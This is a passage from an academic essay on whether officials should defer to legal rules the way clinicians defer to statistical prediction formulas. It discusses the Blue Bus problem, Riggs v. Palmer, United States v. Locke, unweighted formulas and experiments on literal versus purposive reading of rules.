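*The Importance of 'The Gap'* (Sherwin 2016) considers a more promising defense of habit, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on plans. People have limited time to think, so it can be rational to form a sensible intention and act on it later without reopening the question. A driver who has resolved to stop at every stop sign may be rational to stop even when the roads are empty, as long as she does not reconsider. But she can see that they are empty, and once she concludes that stopping is pointless, Bratman's theory no longer supports her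 earlier intention.

She might avoid that conclusion by refusing to think about what she sees. Sherwin compares this to W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea with passengers. The ship sank, and Clifford held him responsible because he had talked himself out of doubts he had reason to hold. Sherwin accepts that nobody can think through every piece of evidence, but she doubts that people are entitled to ignore whatever they like. She thinks the conflict remains unresolved. Alexander and Sherwin, in *The Rule of Rules*, likewise argue that it cannot be resolved, while Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and “the Gap”*, offers grounds for thinking that it might be.

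A similar conflict can arise in a clinic that forbids overrides, when a clinician knows that Professor Glotz has broken his leg. But the clinic and the clinician both want a correct forecast, so if she reports the broken leg, the clinic has good reason to correct the forecast and add a line to its form. The lawmaker, by contrast, may know all the facts about the driver, agree that the driver should not have stopped, and still refuse to change the rule.

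### The person who bears the cost

Someone who suffers from an error takes little comfort in there being fewer errors overall. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* recounts the road accident behind the best-known discussion of what courts owe such a person. At about one in the morning on January 6, 1941, a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as "a great, big, long wide affair". But the Rapid Transit company had the only license to run buses on that route, and its timetable listed a bus leaving nearby at 12:45.

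The trial judge would not let a jury consider her claim, and the state's highest court agreed with him. It accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps favored her, but held that she also needed direct evidence that the bus was Rapid Transit's. Lawyers and philosophers usually discuss a simpler version, in which the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town and no other evidence connects it to the accident. An 80% chance is well above the threshold of one half in civil cases, but most American courts would still reject the claim.

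The company understandably complains that Smith has shown something about buses in general but nothing about what its driver did that night. When a court relies on an algorithm, people likewise complain that what is true of many similar people has not been shown to be true of them.

Schauer answers by supposing that Smith had instead testified that she saw the company's name on the bus. It was a foggy night, the crash had knocked off her glasses, and the bus was 300 feet away and moving off at thirty miles an hour. She mentioned the name only after seeing a lawyer. A court would almost certainly let a jury hear this testimony, although the chance that she was right might be well below 80%. If courts prefer such testimony to the figures, they cannot be doing so for the sake of accuracy.

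In a hundred such accidents, holding the Blue Bus Company liable every time would be wrong in about 20, and rejecting every claim would be wrong in about 80. But the 20 errors would all fall on Blue Bus, which would pay for all hundred accidents while its smaller rival paid for none of those it caused. A statistician might have Blue Bus pay $800 of every $1,000 in damages. If the rival paid the other $200, each company would pay over time for roughly the harm it did. Courts very rarely divide damages like this. They award everything or nothing, as do many decision-makers outside the law. For example, a hockey referee who is 75% sure of a foul cannot send the player off for 90 seconds instead of two minutes.

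Another problem with the complaint is that, as Schauer points out, judgments of individual cases also rest on generalizations. To treat like cases alike, a judge needs a general view of which similarities count, just as someone designing a formula does. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a judge sentencing a heroin courier considered how much other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same New York airport. The defendant also worked as a toll collector, but nobody proposed comparing him with other toll collectors.

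Requiring individual proof does not always protect the person who stands to be harmed, either. Warren McCleskey, a Georgia prisoner sentenced to death, challenged his sentence with a statistical study in which people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed black victims. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, reasoning that even if the study was sound, it did not show that anyone had discriminated against McCleskey himself.

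The careful fifteen-year-old's complaint differs from the bus company's. The company can object that nobody has proved its bus caused the accident, as the law requires. She has no such objection, because the law requires proof only that she is fifteen, and the licensing office has it. Proving that she drives well would not help her. Her complaint is against the lawmakers who chose age as the test. They can answer that the line applies to everyone, that officials would make more mistakes without it, and that she has only a year to wait. That answer would be much weaker if the rule did her more harm. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention laws that require life imprisonment for anyone convicted of three felonies. If a man's third felony was a minor theft, it is hard to see how fewer mistakes in other people's sentences could justify imprisoning him for life.

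### Errors of unequal weight

The 1,000-case example counted all errors equally. Suppose instead that the rule is a criminal one, that its misfires punish people who do not deserve it, and that mistaken departures let off people who do. If we follow Blackstone and treat an undeserved punishment as ten times as bad as an undeserved escape, the 100 misfires have a total weight of 1,000. Allowing departures leaves 40 misfires, with a weight of 400, and adds 90 mistaken departures, with a weight of 90. The total weight falls to 490, even though the number of errors rises from 100 to 130. In this example, departures are worth allowing whenever a misfire is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken departure.

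Unequal weights on errors are therefore a reason to let officials depart from criminal rules to show mercy and to forbid departures that punish. Scoring for predictions can also weight errors unequally, so this does not set law apart from prediction. In an ordinary civil case, where the weights are about equal, a simple count of errors is a better guide.

Weights also don't fully explain the reluctance to convict on statistics. In another standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one refuses, and no evidence shows which one refused. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% that Blackstone's ratio requires. Convicting all 100 would produce one wrongful conviction, which the ratio weights as 10 wrongful acquittals, while acquitting them all would produce 99 wrongful acquittals. Many people still think that a court should not convict.

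The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that the evidence against the innocent prisoner is the same as the evidence against everyone else. An eyewitness, by contrast, would probably not have named him if he had stayed out of the attack. They think this matters to courts because it affects incentives. A prisoner who knows he will be convicted for being in the yard, whatever he does there, loses one reason to keep out of the fight. This weakens the law to varying degrees, since many people refrain from assault because it is wrong, and few know how courts treat statistics.

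Even when a legal rule gives a bad result, people usually still have an incentive to obey it. A skilled driver ticketed for doing sixty on an empty road could have avoided the ticket by keeping to the posted limit, but a prisoner whose parole score is low partly because he was nineteen when he committed his offense cannot change how old he was.

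## Have legal rules been tested as prediction rules have?

Meehl wanted researchers to test a formula on cases they had not used to build it. The reason to defer to a formula is its record on such cases.

Few legal rules have been tested as prediction rules have. Some come from bargaining, like the imaginary council's rule, which bans vehicles but not radios because the members could agree only on vehicles. Others, such as the ban on torture, come from moral conviction. Judges inherited many property rules from older practice and made others to decide a single dispute. Hardly any of the people involved were looking for the wording that would produce the fewest errors in new cases.

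A rule's origin does not show that it is inaccurate. A formula chosen at random would deserve trust if it kept predicting well, and a legal rule that began as a compromise could also be accurate. But usually nobody has counted how often a legal rule gives the right result, so anyone who wants to follow one because it is more reliable than their own judgment needs some other evidence that it is.

### Common sense and its rivals

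Lawmakers start from beliefs about behavior, for example that longer sentences deter more people. In a 1971 article, Meehl called such beliefs "fireside inductions." A later version of the article, *Law and the fireside inductions (with postscript)* (Meehl, 1989), describes them as common-sense, anecdotal, introspective and culturally transmitted. Legislators and judges have relied on them in making and enforcing law.

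Meehl thought such common knowledge had considerable sources of error. Bishop and Trout give the example of unstructured interviews. Most people think they can learn a lot about an applicant by talking to her, but hiring and admissions officers predict less accurately when they hold these interviews than when they do not. A statute requiring parole boards to interview every prisoner to improve their forecasts would probably rest on a mistake, although there might be other reasons to hear prisoners.

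Meehl thought the behavioral sciences had methodological problems that often made their general conclusions as dubious as those of lawyers. Applying laboratory findings to other people in other conditions is risky. Statistics from old files show which facts go together but leave the causes unclear. He thought the best data would often come from real-life quasi-experiments, in which researchers study the effects of a change they did not assign at random.

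His doubts about old files are compatible with their use in parole formulas, because a forecast can be accurate without identifying a cause. Suppose that fifteen-year-old drivers crash twice as often as eighteen-year-olds. An insurer can use that figure without explaining it, but a legislature that wants fewer crashes has to know the reason for it. Raising the driving age will help if fifteen-year-olds crash because they are immature, but if they crash because they are beginners, it will mostly produce eighteen-year-old beginners. A legal rule that aims to change behavior is therefore harder to test than a forecast, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

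In a well-known case, Connecticut began a crackdown on speeding at the end of 1955, and traffic deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 the next. The governor credited the crackdown. But in 1968 Donald Campbell and H. Laurence Ross pointed out that deaths had been unusually high in 1955, so they would probably have fallen anyway. Legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and a simple before-and-after comparison then overstates the effect of their rules.

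### Rules made from the case at hand

Judges make rules too, usually because they have to decide a lawsuit. The law they develop this way is called the common law, and Oliver Wendell Holmes thought one of its merits was that judges decide the case first and determine the principle afterward. The usual argument for this method is that a real dispute lets a judge see how a rule will work in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the dispute is more likely to mislead her, because her rule will govern many future cases and she sees only the present one vividly.

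He relies on research on how people judge a class of events from one example. People overestimate the chance of a hurricane if there was one last week. The first example they consider also affects their estimates of later ones, even when they know this. A judge has a further difficulty because she must also decide the case she is learning from. She will want a fair result for the people in front of her, and the rule that most directly produces it may work badly for others.

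Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper for libel. The Supreme Court had almost no experience with libel, and the case involved a powerful plaintiff and a jury that wanted to punish supporters of the civil rights movement. The Court adopted a rule, known as "actual malice," that made it very hard for public officials to win such suits. No other country adopted it in the next forty years. Schauer claims that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for one about libel and public figures, though he does not claim that the rule they adopted was wrong.

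In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court had to decide what kinds of expert testimony judges should admit. The expert in the case blamed a defect for the failure of a bald tire that had been badly repaired more than once. The Court's rule was well suited to keeping out bogus experts, but the justices had no serious data on how many future experts would be bogus.

The same problem arises when judges decide whether to change a rule. Schauer observes that a rule that is right 99% of the time is usually a good one, but it may look bad to a court that mostly sees the other 1%. Suppose a rule applies to 10,000 cases and gives a bad result in 100 of them. People challenge 60 of the bad results in court and only 40 of the 9,900 good ones. The court then sees 100 cases, and the rule is wrong in 60 of them. A statistician who fitted a parole formula to a sample chosen this way would get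 a very poor one.

Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative. He also relies heavily on experiments that did not involve judges, and Meehl considered that sort of extrapolation risky. In some of the studies he cites, however, the subjects were judges, and an initial figure influenced their damage awards.

A particular case can mislead legislators as well as courts. Schauer mentions Megan's Law, which followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl and requires officials to notify communities about sex offenders. But a legislature can study a whole field before anything terrible happens in it, whereas a common-law court almost always has a particular case before it.

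Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts Schauer's main point but thinks he overlooks two old habits of judges. Before they decide a case, they look for precedents, earlier decisions that may contain a rule for it, so a judge tempted to change a rule because of one bad result will usually find at least one case in which the rule worked well. If no precedent applies, judges look for analogies. Sherwin's example is a dispute over a cave between the owner of the land above it and the owner of its entrance. Earlier courts had given minerals to the owner of the surface, so the court could treat the cave the same way. She thinks the comparison itself proves nothing, since caves resemble minerals only if there is a good reason for one rule to cover both. But judges read about many different situations while they search for comparisons, and they tend to extend the law in small steps.

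Sherwin says that she has no data, so her reply is only a plausible account of how judges might avoid the error. It also doesn't account for how the earlier cases were selected. They were lawsuits too, and often reached the courts for the same reasons as the new one. In the example above, a judge who carefully read all 100 challenged cases would still think that the rule was wrong more often than right. Reading them would keep her from fixing on the facts of one case, but she still would not know about the 9,900 results that nobody challenged.

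### Formulas with careless weights

A rule may not have to be carefully made to do better than the people who apply it. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested formulas whose weights they had not fitted to any outcomes. In some formulas they gave every fact the same weight. In others they used random weights but made sure each fact counted in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, always raised a student's predicted success.

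One of their data sets concerned graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings the faculty later gave the students. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.39, and the formula with equal weights reached 0.48. Weights that the researchers fitted to some of the students and tested on others reached only 0.38. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights can reflect chance patterns in a small sample.

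Bishop and Trout explain this by what statisticians call the flat maximum principle. In most predictions about people, even the best formula is not very reliable, and the most useful facts overlap in what they tell us. The exact weights then make little difference. Suppose a formula uses two facts, measured on the same scale, that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The best weights are 3 and 1, and with them the formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. If someone uses weights a and b instead, the correlation is

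0.50 × (3.5a + 2.5b) / √(13(a² + b² + ab))

| Weights | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (the best) | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 (equal) | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 (the wrong way round) | 0.42 |
| 1 and −1 (the second fact counted in the wrong direction) | 0.14 |

Swapping the weights of two facts reduces a rule's accuracy fairly little, because people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Counting a fact in the wrong direction reduces accuracy much more.

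The best answer to the complaint that nobody has tested legal rules is that legislators may not need the ideal rule. If they know which facts matter and in which direction, a rough rule may still make fewer mistakes than officials who judge each case for themselves. Dana and Thomas found that models built only from clinicians' speculations predicted well, which gives this answer some support, since a legislator's hunches might be good enough too.

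But the result depends on conditions that many legal rules do not meet. Dawes and Corrigan knew what they were trying to predict, so they could choose relevant facts and later check the predictions. A legislature that wants to reduce crashes can do the same when it sets a driving age. Supporters of an endangered species law may disagree about what outcome would show that it worked. When lawmakers chose which side of the road people should drive on, there was no correct answer to predict.

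Even when everyone agrees on the aim, common sense can be wrong about whether a measure helps or harms. When researchers compared randomly chosen groups, teenagers taken into prisons to frighten them away from crime offended more on average than those who did not go, although such programs sound sensible.

Many legal rules also combine facts differently from these formulas. Equal weights work partly because the formula adds up several facts, so a misleading fact matters less when the others are accurate guides. A minimum driving age uses one fact, and nothing else about the applicant can offset it. Other rules require several conditions at once. Suppose a law allowed parole only to prisoners who were at least 26, had a job waiting and had never been in prison before. A man of 25 who met the other two conditions would be denied parole, although a formula that added up the same facts might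 rate him a very good risk. The studies of careless weights therefore support a points system more than they support a typical statute.

### Long survival and many minds

Old rules may have another substitute for testing. In 1790 Edmund Burke argued against the French revolutionaries that each person has only a small private stock of reason and does better to draw on what nations have learned over the ages. Friedrich Hayek later suggested how useful rules might survive without anyone understanding them. In his account, groups follow different rules, those with better rules prosper, and other groups copy them or decline.

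Sunstein examined such arguments in *A Constitution of Many Minds* (2009), partly using a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question independently and has a 60% chance of being right. The majority in a group of three will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. If hundreds of judges over two centuries have thought a rule was sound, their agreement could be better evidence than any one person's doubts.

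The theorem counts against a tradition if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires people to judge for themselves but, as Sunstein points out, those who keep up a tradition may just be following their predecessors. If one judge adopted a rule in 1800 and a hundred others applied it because they had to follow precedent, only one person's judgment supports it. This is a problem for anyone who recommends deferring to old rules because they are wise, since the more faithfully people have deferred to a rule, the weaker its survival is as evidence that it is good.

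People harmed by bad rules might still get rid of them through lawsuits. The economist Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that inefficient rules cause more lawsuits than efficient ones, which gives judges more chances to change them. In 1982 he suggested that the efficiency of the common law might owe more to historical circumstances than to its method. Schauer adds that people go to trial mainly when each side thinks it could win. If a rule is clear but bad, the side it disfavors will usually settle, and judges may never reconsider the rule. A mistake can also spread into neighboring areas of law and remain there after judges correct the original decision.

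Some rules also last because the people they harm have little power. For centuries the English common law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. The rule's long survival is poor evidence of how well it served wives, who could not vote or sit as judges.

A rule's survival is better evidence that it works when people are free to avoid the rule and would know if it hurt them. Suppose the law puts the risk of damaged goods on the seller unless the parties agree otherwise. Each new contract gives merchants a reason to reconsider the rule. If they could easily change it but most did not for a hundred years, it probably suits them.

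### How formulas and statutes grow old

Legal rules and formulas may both stop working over time, but researchers can update a formula by fitting new weights to recent outcomes. The federal parole authorities issued revised versions of the salient factor score in 1981 and 1998.

A statute stays the same until the legislature amends it, even if everybody knows it is out of date. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. That was a substantial sum in 1791, but no judge may adjust it for inflation. Legislators can prepare for change by linking an amount to prices or giving a law an expiration date, but they often do neither.

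Judges have more freedom with rules they made themselves. Sherwin says that loyalty to precedent may keep them from adapting a rule to new conditions, but they can overrule one that now seems to cause more errors than it prevents. She also recommends that they treat a rule as binding only after a good number of decisions have endorsed it. For both methods, judges need some idea of how often the rule goes wrong, and the cases that reach court are a poor guide to that.

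A rule's age can therefore affect whether officials should defer to it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the same officials did harm by departing from the rule when it misfired 100 times and did good when it misfired 300 times. A statute could move from the first situation to the second over fifty years even if its text stayed the same. A parole board that checks its score every few years would notice such a change, but most officials who apply statutes have nothing similar to check.

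### Legal rules that rest on data

Some legal rules come from a study of records. When the United States Sentencing Commission wrote the federal sentencing guidelines that took effect in 1987, it used data from 10,000 presentence investigations, the reports judges receive before sentencing. The data helped the commission estimate what sentences judges had been giving, but did not show which sentences had prevented crime or been just.

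Guidelines of this kind resemble a formula that psychologists fit to an expert's past judgments instead of to outcomes. Such formulas often predict better than the expert, because they apply the expert's usual weights consistently. In the Oregon study, a model of the committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.25 with the later ratings, compared with the committee's 0.19. But a formula fit to experts' judgments reproduces any mistake they share. If nearly all judges had been too harsh toward one kind of offender, guidelines based on their average sentences would be too harsh as well.

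The guidelines assign points for a defendant's criminal record. In 2005, the commission compared how well these points and the salient factor score predicted new offenses, and found that the salient factor score did better. This part of the guidelines is almost completely analogous to a prediction rule, because researchers can measure how often each method fails and the commission can change the points.

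The comparison holds less well for the federal parole guidelines as a whole, because they are also based on how severe the offense was. If the guidelines recommend forty months for a robbery and a critic thinks thirty would be enough punishment, later arrests can't show which is right.

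## Is finding a misfire of a legal rule like noticing a broken leg?

Anyone who hears that Professor Glotz has broken his leg will stop expecting him at the movies. Several things make this exception easy. The break is a physical fact that an X-ray can confirm. Everyone agrees about its effect, because people in casts mostly stay at home. And by the end of Friday evening he will have gone or not, so anyone who guessed wrong will find out.

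Judges also meet cases in which an exception seems immediately obvious. Three American decisions show how closely such cases resemble the broken leg case.

### A sheriff, a murderer and a miner

In February 1867, a mail carrier named Farris was traveling with the mail on a steamboat from Louisville to Cincinnati when a county sheriff, Kirby, came aboard with several helpers and arrested him. A Kentucky grand jury had indicted Farris for murder, and Kirby had warrants from the Kentucky court. Federal prosecutors then charged Kirby and his helpers under an 1825 act that imposed a fine of up to $100 on anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed or delayed the mail or its carrier. The case, *United States v. Kirby*, reached the U.S. Supreme Court in its December 1868 term.

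The government did not dispute these facts but argued that they were no defense even if true. The lower court's judges disagreed about whether the act covered the arrest, and earlier decisions pointed both ways. In 1810 a federal judge in Maryland had rejected the excuse of an innkeeper who held the mail's horses to secure payment for their keep. Another judge had held that the law did not protect a driver who drove the mail too fast through a crowded city.

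Justice Stephen Field wrote for the Court that the sheriff had committed no crime. He reasoned that a short delay to the mail does the public far less harm than a rule that would put mail carriers beyond arrest for serious crimes. He also appealed to common sense, citing two old laws. A Bologna law that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit, and an English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison did not apply to a prisoner who fled from a fire.

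Field's ruling concerned arrest on a charge, so it would have been just as sound if a jury had later acquitted Farris. It might have counted against the ruling if sheriffs had started to arrest mail carriers on flimsy charges, and the post office could have recorded the delays. But even perfect records would not show how many late letters are as bad as one suspected murderer at large.

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the result was harder to reconcile with the words of the law. Francis Palmer, a New York farmer, had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who was sixteen, lived with him and knew what the will contained. Elmer feared that his grandfather would change it, so he poisoned him. Palmer's two daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting, and the judges thought the only question was whether he could have the property.

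Judge Robert Earl admitted that the inheritance statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. He rejected that reading because he thought lawmakers could never have intended such a result and because the common law lets no one acquire property by his own crime. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, Judge Gray dissented even though he would have liked to agree. The legislature had prescribed exactly how people could make and revoke wills, and it had made no exception for heirs who kill. Gray also thought that the criminal courts had already punished Elmer and that judges in a civil case had no power to add to the penalty.

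Both judges knew every relevant fact and neither wanted a murderer to profit, but they disagreed about whether a court may prevent that without a statute. Nothing Elmer did afterward could have settled that disagreement. Gray did raise one question of fact when he pointed out that Palmer might not have wanted his daughters to have the estate. A letter could have shown Palmer's wishes, but not whether a court could act on them when he had left a valid will that conflicted with them.

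Schauer's example of a misdrafted deadline comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Locke* (1985). A 1976 act required people with mining claims on federal land to file papers every year "prior to December 31" and treated their claims as abandoned if they did not. The Lockes and their partners had ten claims near Ely, Nevada, which had brought in more than a million dollars in a single year. They filed on December 31, 1980. One of their employees swore that federal officials in Ely had told her this would be in time, and an official pamphlet from 1978 had made the same mistake. A 1955 law prevented the owners from staking the claims again. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the owners had lost their claims.

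Congress had passed the act partly to clear away stale claims, many of them dormant for decades. A business with that income was clearly not a stale claim. Judged by this purpose, the misfire was about as easy to see as a broken leg, yet six justices enforced the deadline. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that nearly any date would serve a filing deadline's purpose equally well, so a court would have nothing to guide it in looking for the date Congress really had in mind. Justice Powell, dissenting in *United States v. Locke*, thought that the end of the year was the more reasonable date and that such an uncertain deadline did not give owners clear notice of what they had to do.

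Suppose an archivist found a draft of the act that read "on or before December 31." The draft would prove that someone had made a mistake, but the justices would still have to decide whether an owner may rely on what Congress meant to write.

| Case | Facts in dispute | Judgment that decided it | What a later discovery or event could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | None, once someone looks at the leg | People with broken legs seldom go to the movies | Whether he went |
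| *Kirby* | None | Arresting a murder suspect matters more than prompt mail | How much delay such arrests cause, but not how much is too much |
| *Riggs* | None | A court may stop a murderer from profiting without waiting for a statute | What the grandfather wanted, but not whether a court may act on it |
| *Locke* | None about the filing, though the record of the officials' advice was incomplete | Courts should apply a deadline as written, even when the loss is severe | What Congress meant to write, but not whether its meaning should outweigh its words |

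The facts before the courts were as clear as a broken leg, but the courts disagreed about what followed from them. No later event could settle the disagreement the way waiting until Friday evening would show whether the man with the broken leg went to the movies.

They also differed from the clinician in how they described their own decisions. Everyone knows what the actuarial table predicted about Glotz and can see that the clinician overrode it. Field wrote that people obstruct the mail "wilfully" only if they intend to, and that courts should presume the legislature intended exceptions to avoid absurd results. On his account, the act of 1825 had never covered the sheriff, so he was not departing from it. Earl conceded that he was going against the literal words but still claimed to be carrying out the lawmakers' intention. A court that believes it is interpreting a rule will not record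 its decision as a departure from that rule.

### Substitutes for an audit

Meehl's answer to experts who claimed to see exceptions was to write each claim down and count how many turned out to be right. For departures from legal rules, even the number of claims is hard to establish, for the reason just given, and the number of correct ones is harder still. Earl would have counted *Riggs* as a correct departure, Gray would have counted it as a mistaken one, and no outcome could show which judge was right.

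The legal system has its own ways of marking decisions as mistaken, and the most familiar is reversal on appeal. Elmer had won twice before he lost. In *Preston v. Palmer*, the New York Supreme Court, which is an intermediate court despite its name, suggested that lawmakers might want to stop killers from inheriting, but said that "as it has not been imposed by the legislature, we cannot declare it." Three judges joined that ruling. The state's highest court then reversed it by five votes to two. The ten judges who heard the two appeals were therefore evenly divided, and Elmer lost because the five against him sat on the higher court.

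Appeals do catch plain mistakes, such as a misquoted statute or a document that the trial judge overlooked. But when a higher court reverses a judge for finding a misfire, or for failing to find one, it usually has no more information about the case than she had, so its decision is a second opinion, though a binding one. Reversals are also an incomplete record of mistakes, because many losing parties never appeal.

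Legislators sometimes correct a result too. Most American states have since passed statutes that bar killers from inheriting. These statutes support Earl's view of what the law should be, but they don't settle whether he should have waited for the legislature to act. Gray never defended inheritance by murderers. He thought the legislature should be the one to forbid it, so he would have wanted these statutes. We learn even less when legislators do nothing, because they have little time and little electoral reason to help a few ruined miners.

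Agreement among judges over the years is another possible test. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, drawing on William Meyer's 2024 history of the case, most American courts at first rejected *Riggs* because they thought the judges had overreached. The principle is now firmly established in New York, and courts there have extended it. A 2014 note in the New York Appellate Digest, *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit*, reports a ruling that the husband could not receive his mother-in-law's estate indirectly, through his wife's death. In another case, Judge Ciparick of the state's highest court considered whether the killer's own relatives must lose what the victim's will expressly left them.

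If agreement determined whether a decision was correct, *Riggs* would have been wrong in the 1890s and right today, although the facts of the case are the same. Later judges' agreement is evidence that Earl was right only if those judges were free to disagree. New York's lower courts had to follow *Riggs*, so their agreement is not evidence.

A panel of judges would probably do better than any of these. Each would read a sample of case files without knowing whether the original judge had applied the rule or departed from it, and write down what he or she would have done. Comparing their answers with the original decisions would identify a judge whose departures almost nobody else supports, but not a mistake that the whole panel shares.

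Some departures from legal rules rest on forecasts, and Meehl's method works for those. If a licensing officer grants licenses to fifteen-year-olds because she expects them to drive safely, accident records will eventually show whether they did, but not whether she was entitled to make the exceptions.

### Intuition without feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its failures, while Klein had studied people who seemed skilled at it, such as fire commanders who sensed danger in a burning building before they could explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it should be trusted under two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that cues she can notice are reliably linked to what happens next, and she must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback,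 to learn those links.

Nurses who care for premature babies can learn to sense an infection early, because tests soon confirm or refute their suspicions. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics years ahead seldom have that chance. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling sure is a poor sign of being right, since people can feel just as sure without having had a chance to learn the skill.

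A judge who has spent thirty years deciding whether statutes mean what they appear to say has learned which of her decisions higher courts reversed and which her colleagues admired. She may therefore have become very good at predicting what other judges will accept. But she has not been told which of the apparent misfires she identified were real, so her confidence that she has found another is weak evidence that she has. This is a reason to be wary of departing from legal rules.

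The lack of feedback weakens the opposing case as well. We know that experts tend to see too many broken legs because researchers, such as those who studied the bail judges, checked overrides against outcomes. Nobody has made the same check on judges who decline to apply a statute. Judges may see far too many misfires or, like some of the courts that let killers inherit, too few. A judge who is sure that a rule should stand, as Marshall was in *Locke*, relies on a judgment no better tested than Earl's.

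It is also doubtful that every judgment about a misfire needs the training Kahneman and Klein describe. Their conditions concern skill at reading a situation and anticipating what will happen. Someone who sees that the surgeon in Bologna deserves no punishment isn't anticipating anything, and it is hard to imagine what feedback would improve her judgment. She can instead check whether it survives reflection and whether people with no stake in the matter share it. The judgment about the surgeon does very well on both tests. The judgment that a court should have rescued the Lockes does less well, since six justices considered it for almost five months and rejected it.

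### Experiments on what a rule covers

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida studied how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. An act in their cases could go against both the words of the rule and its purpose, neither, or only one, like the silent electric car at the park gate. Both affected people's answers, but the words had more influence overall. Purpose mattered more when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, and people became more literal when the conditions encouraged analysis.

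The same three researchers and Brian Flanagan reported six more experiments, with 2,180 online workers and 293 law students, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023). The researchers varied morally important details, such as whether an act turned out well or badly and what the person knew at the time. These details changed participants' answers to the seemingly plain question of whether the person had broken the rule. In two of the experiments, participants who had to answer quickly departed more from the rule's literal meaning than those who had to wait.

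So people's moral view of an act can affect what they think a rule requires, as it perhaps did for Field. They may not first work out what the rule requires and then notice that the result is bad. The effect of delay gives officials some reason to take time to think before departing from a rule, but it does not show that the literal answers were better. Time to think might have made people more accurate or just more literal, and the researchers had no criterion for distinguishing the two.

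In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and a larger team ran a survey experiment in 15 countries and several further studies, with 5,794 participants in total. People mostly relied on a rule's letter over its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied considerably between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople and gave less weight to their own moral view of the act. The team also had pairs of people judge cases without communicating. When participants had an incentive to match their partner's answer, they kept closer to the literal meaning.

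This last result suggests that literal reading can help people coordinate, whether or not it is more accurate. Two strangers may have different moral views, but each can expect the other to see the same words. Someone who reads a rule literally for that reason is more like a driver who keeps left because others do than a clinician who trusts a formula.

Few of these participants were judges. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn reported an experiment in which 32 U.S. federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers randomly assigned each judge a strong or weak precedent and either a more or a less sympathetic defendant. The strength of the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the choice of defendant had a strong one. Neither result was apparent from the judges' written reasons.

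That was a small sample and a single case, but it suggests another obstacle to an audit, because the reasons in the file may not be the ones that moved the judge. Meyer suspects that in *Riggs*, too, the majority was driven by something else, moral outrage that Elmer had served only four years for murder. Earl insists in the majority opinion that the ruling did not punish Elmer further.

### Equity and absurd results

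If no one can audit departures, lawyers need another way to control them. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws must be general, although on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. When the lawmaker has overlooked a case, equity corrects the law by supplying what he would have said if he had been present. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. In *Riggs*, Earl quoted a similar test, in which the judge imagines the lawmaker in the room, asks whether he meant to include this case, and gives the answer an upright and reasonable man would give.

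The judge's imagined lawmaker cannot disagree with her. If she supposes that he is upright and reasonable, she will probably also suppose that he shares her opinion. If legislators voted for the law for conflicting reasons, she has to choose which of them to imagine. Equity also does not specify how bad a result must be before she corrects it.

The doctrine against absurd results can set a higher bar. Under Field's broad version in *Kirby*, courts should limit general words that would lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence". If injustice is enough, judges can do almost anything under this doctrine that they could do under equity. The majority in *Locke* used a narrower test from an earlier decision, under which courts reject a literal reading if the result is "demonstrably at odds with the intentions of its drafters". Punishing the surgeon would presumably fail both tests.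 Six justices thought that taking a mine from people who filed one day late passed the narrower test, though plenty of people would call it absurd.

The legal scholar John Manning objected in 2003 that odd wording may be part of a legislative compromise, which a court can upset by correcting the wording. This objection is serious for a rule that bans vehicles from a park but allows radios. It is much weaker in the surgeon's case, because it is hard to imagine that anyone bargained for his punishment.

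### Schauer's presumption

Schauer finds a different kind of limit in American law, a presumption in favor of rules, and he calls his account presumptive positivism. Positivism here is the view that judges decide cases by a limited set of rules, identifiable by their source, without consulting society's other values. Critics such as Duncan Kennedy and Ronald Dworkin had denied this, and *Riggs* was one of Dworkin's main examples. As Schauer reads them, they argue that if a judge may ever set a rule aside for an outside reason, she must check in every case whether to do so, so that all of society's values bear on every case and the limited set of rules is an illusion.

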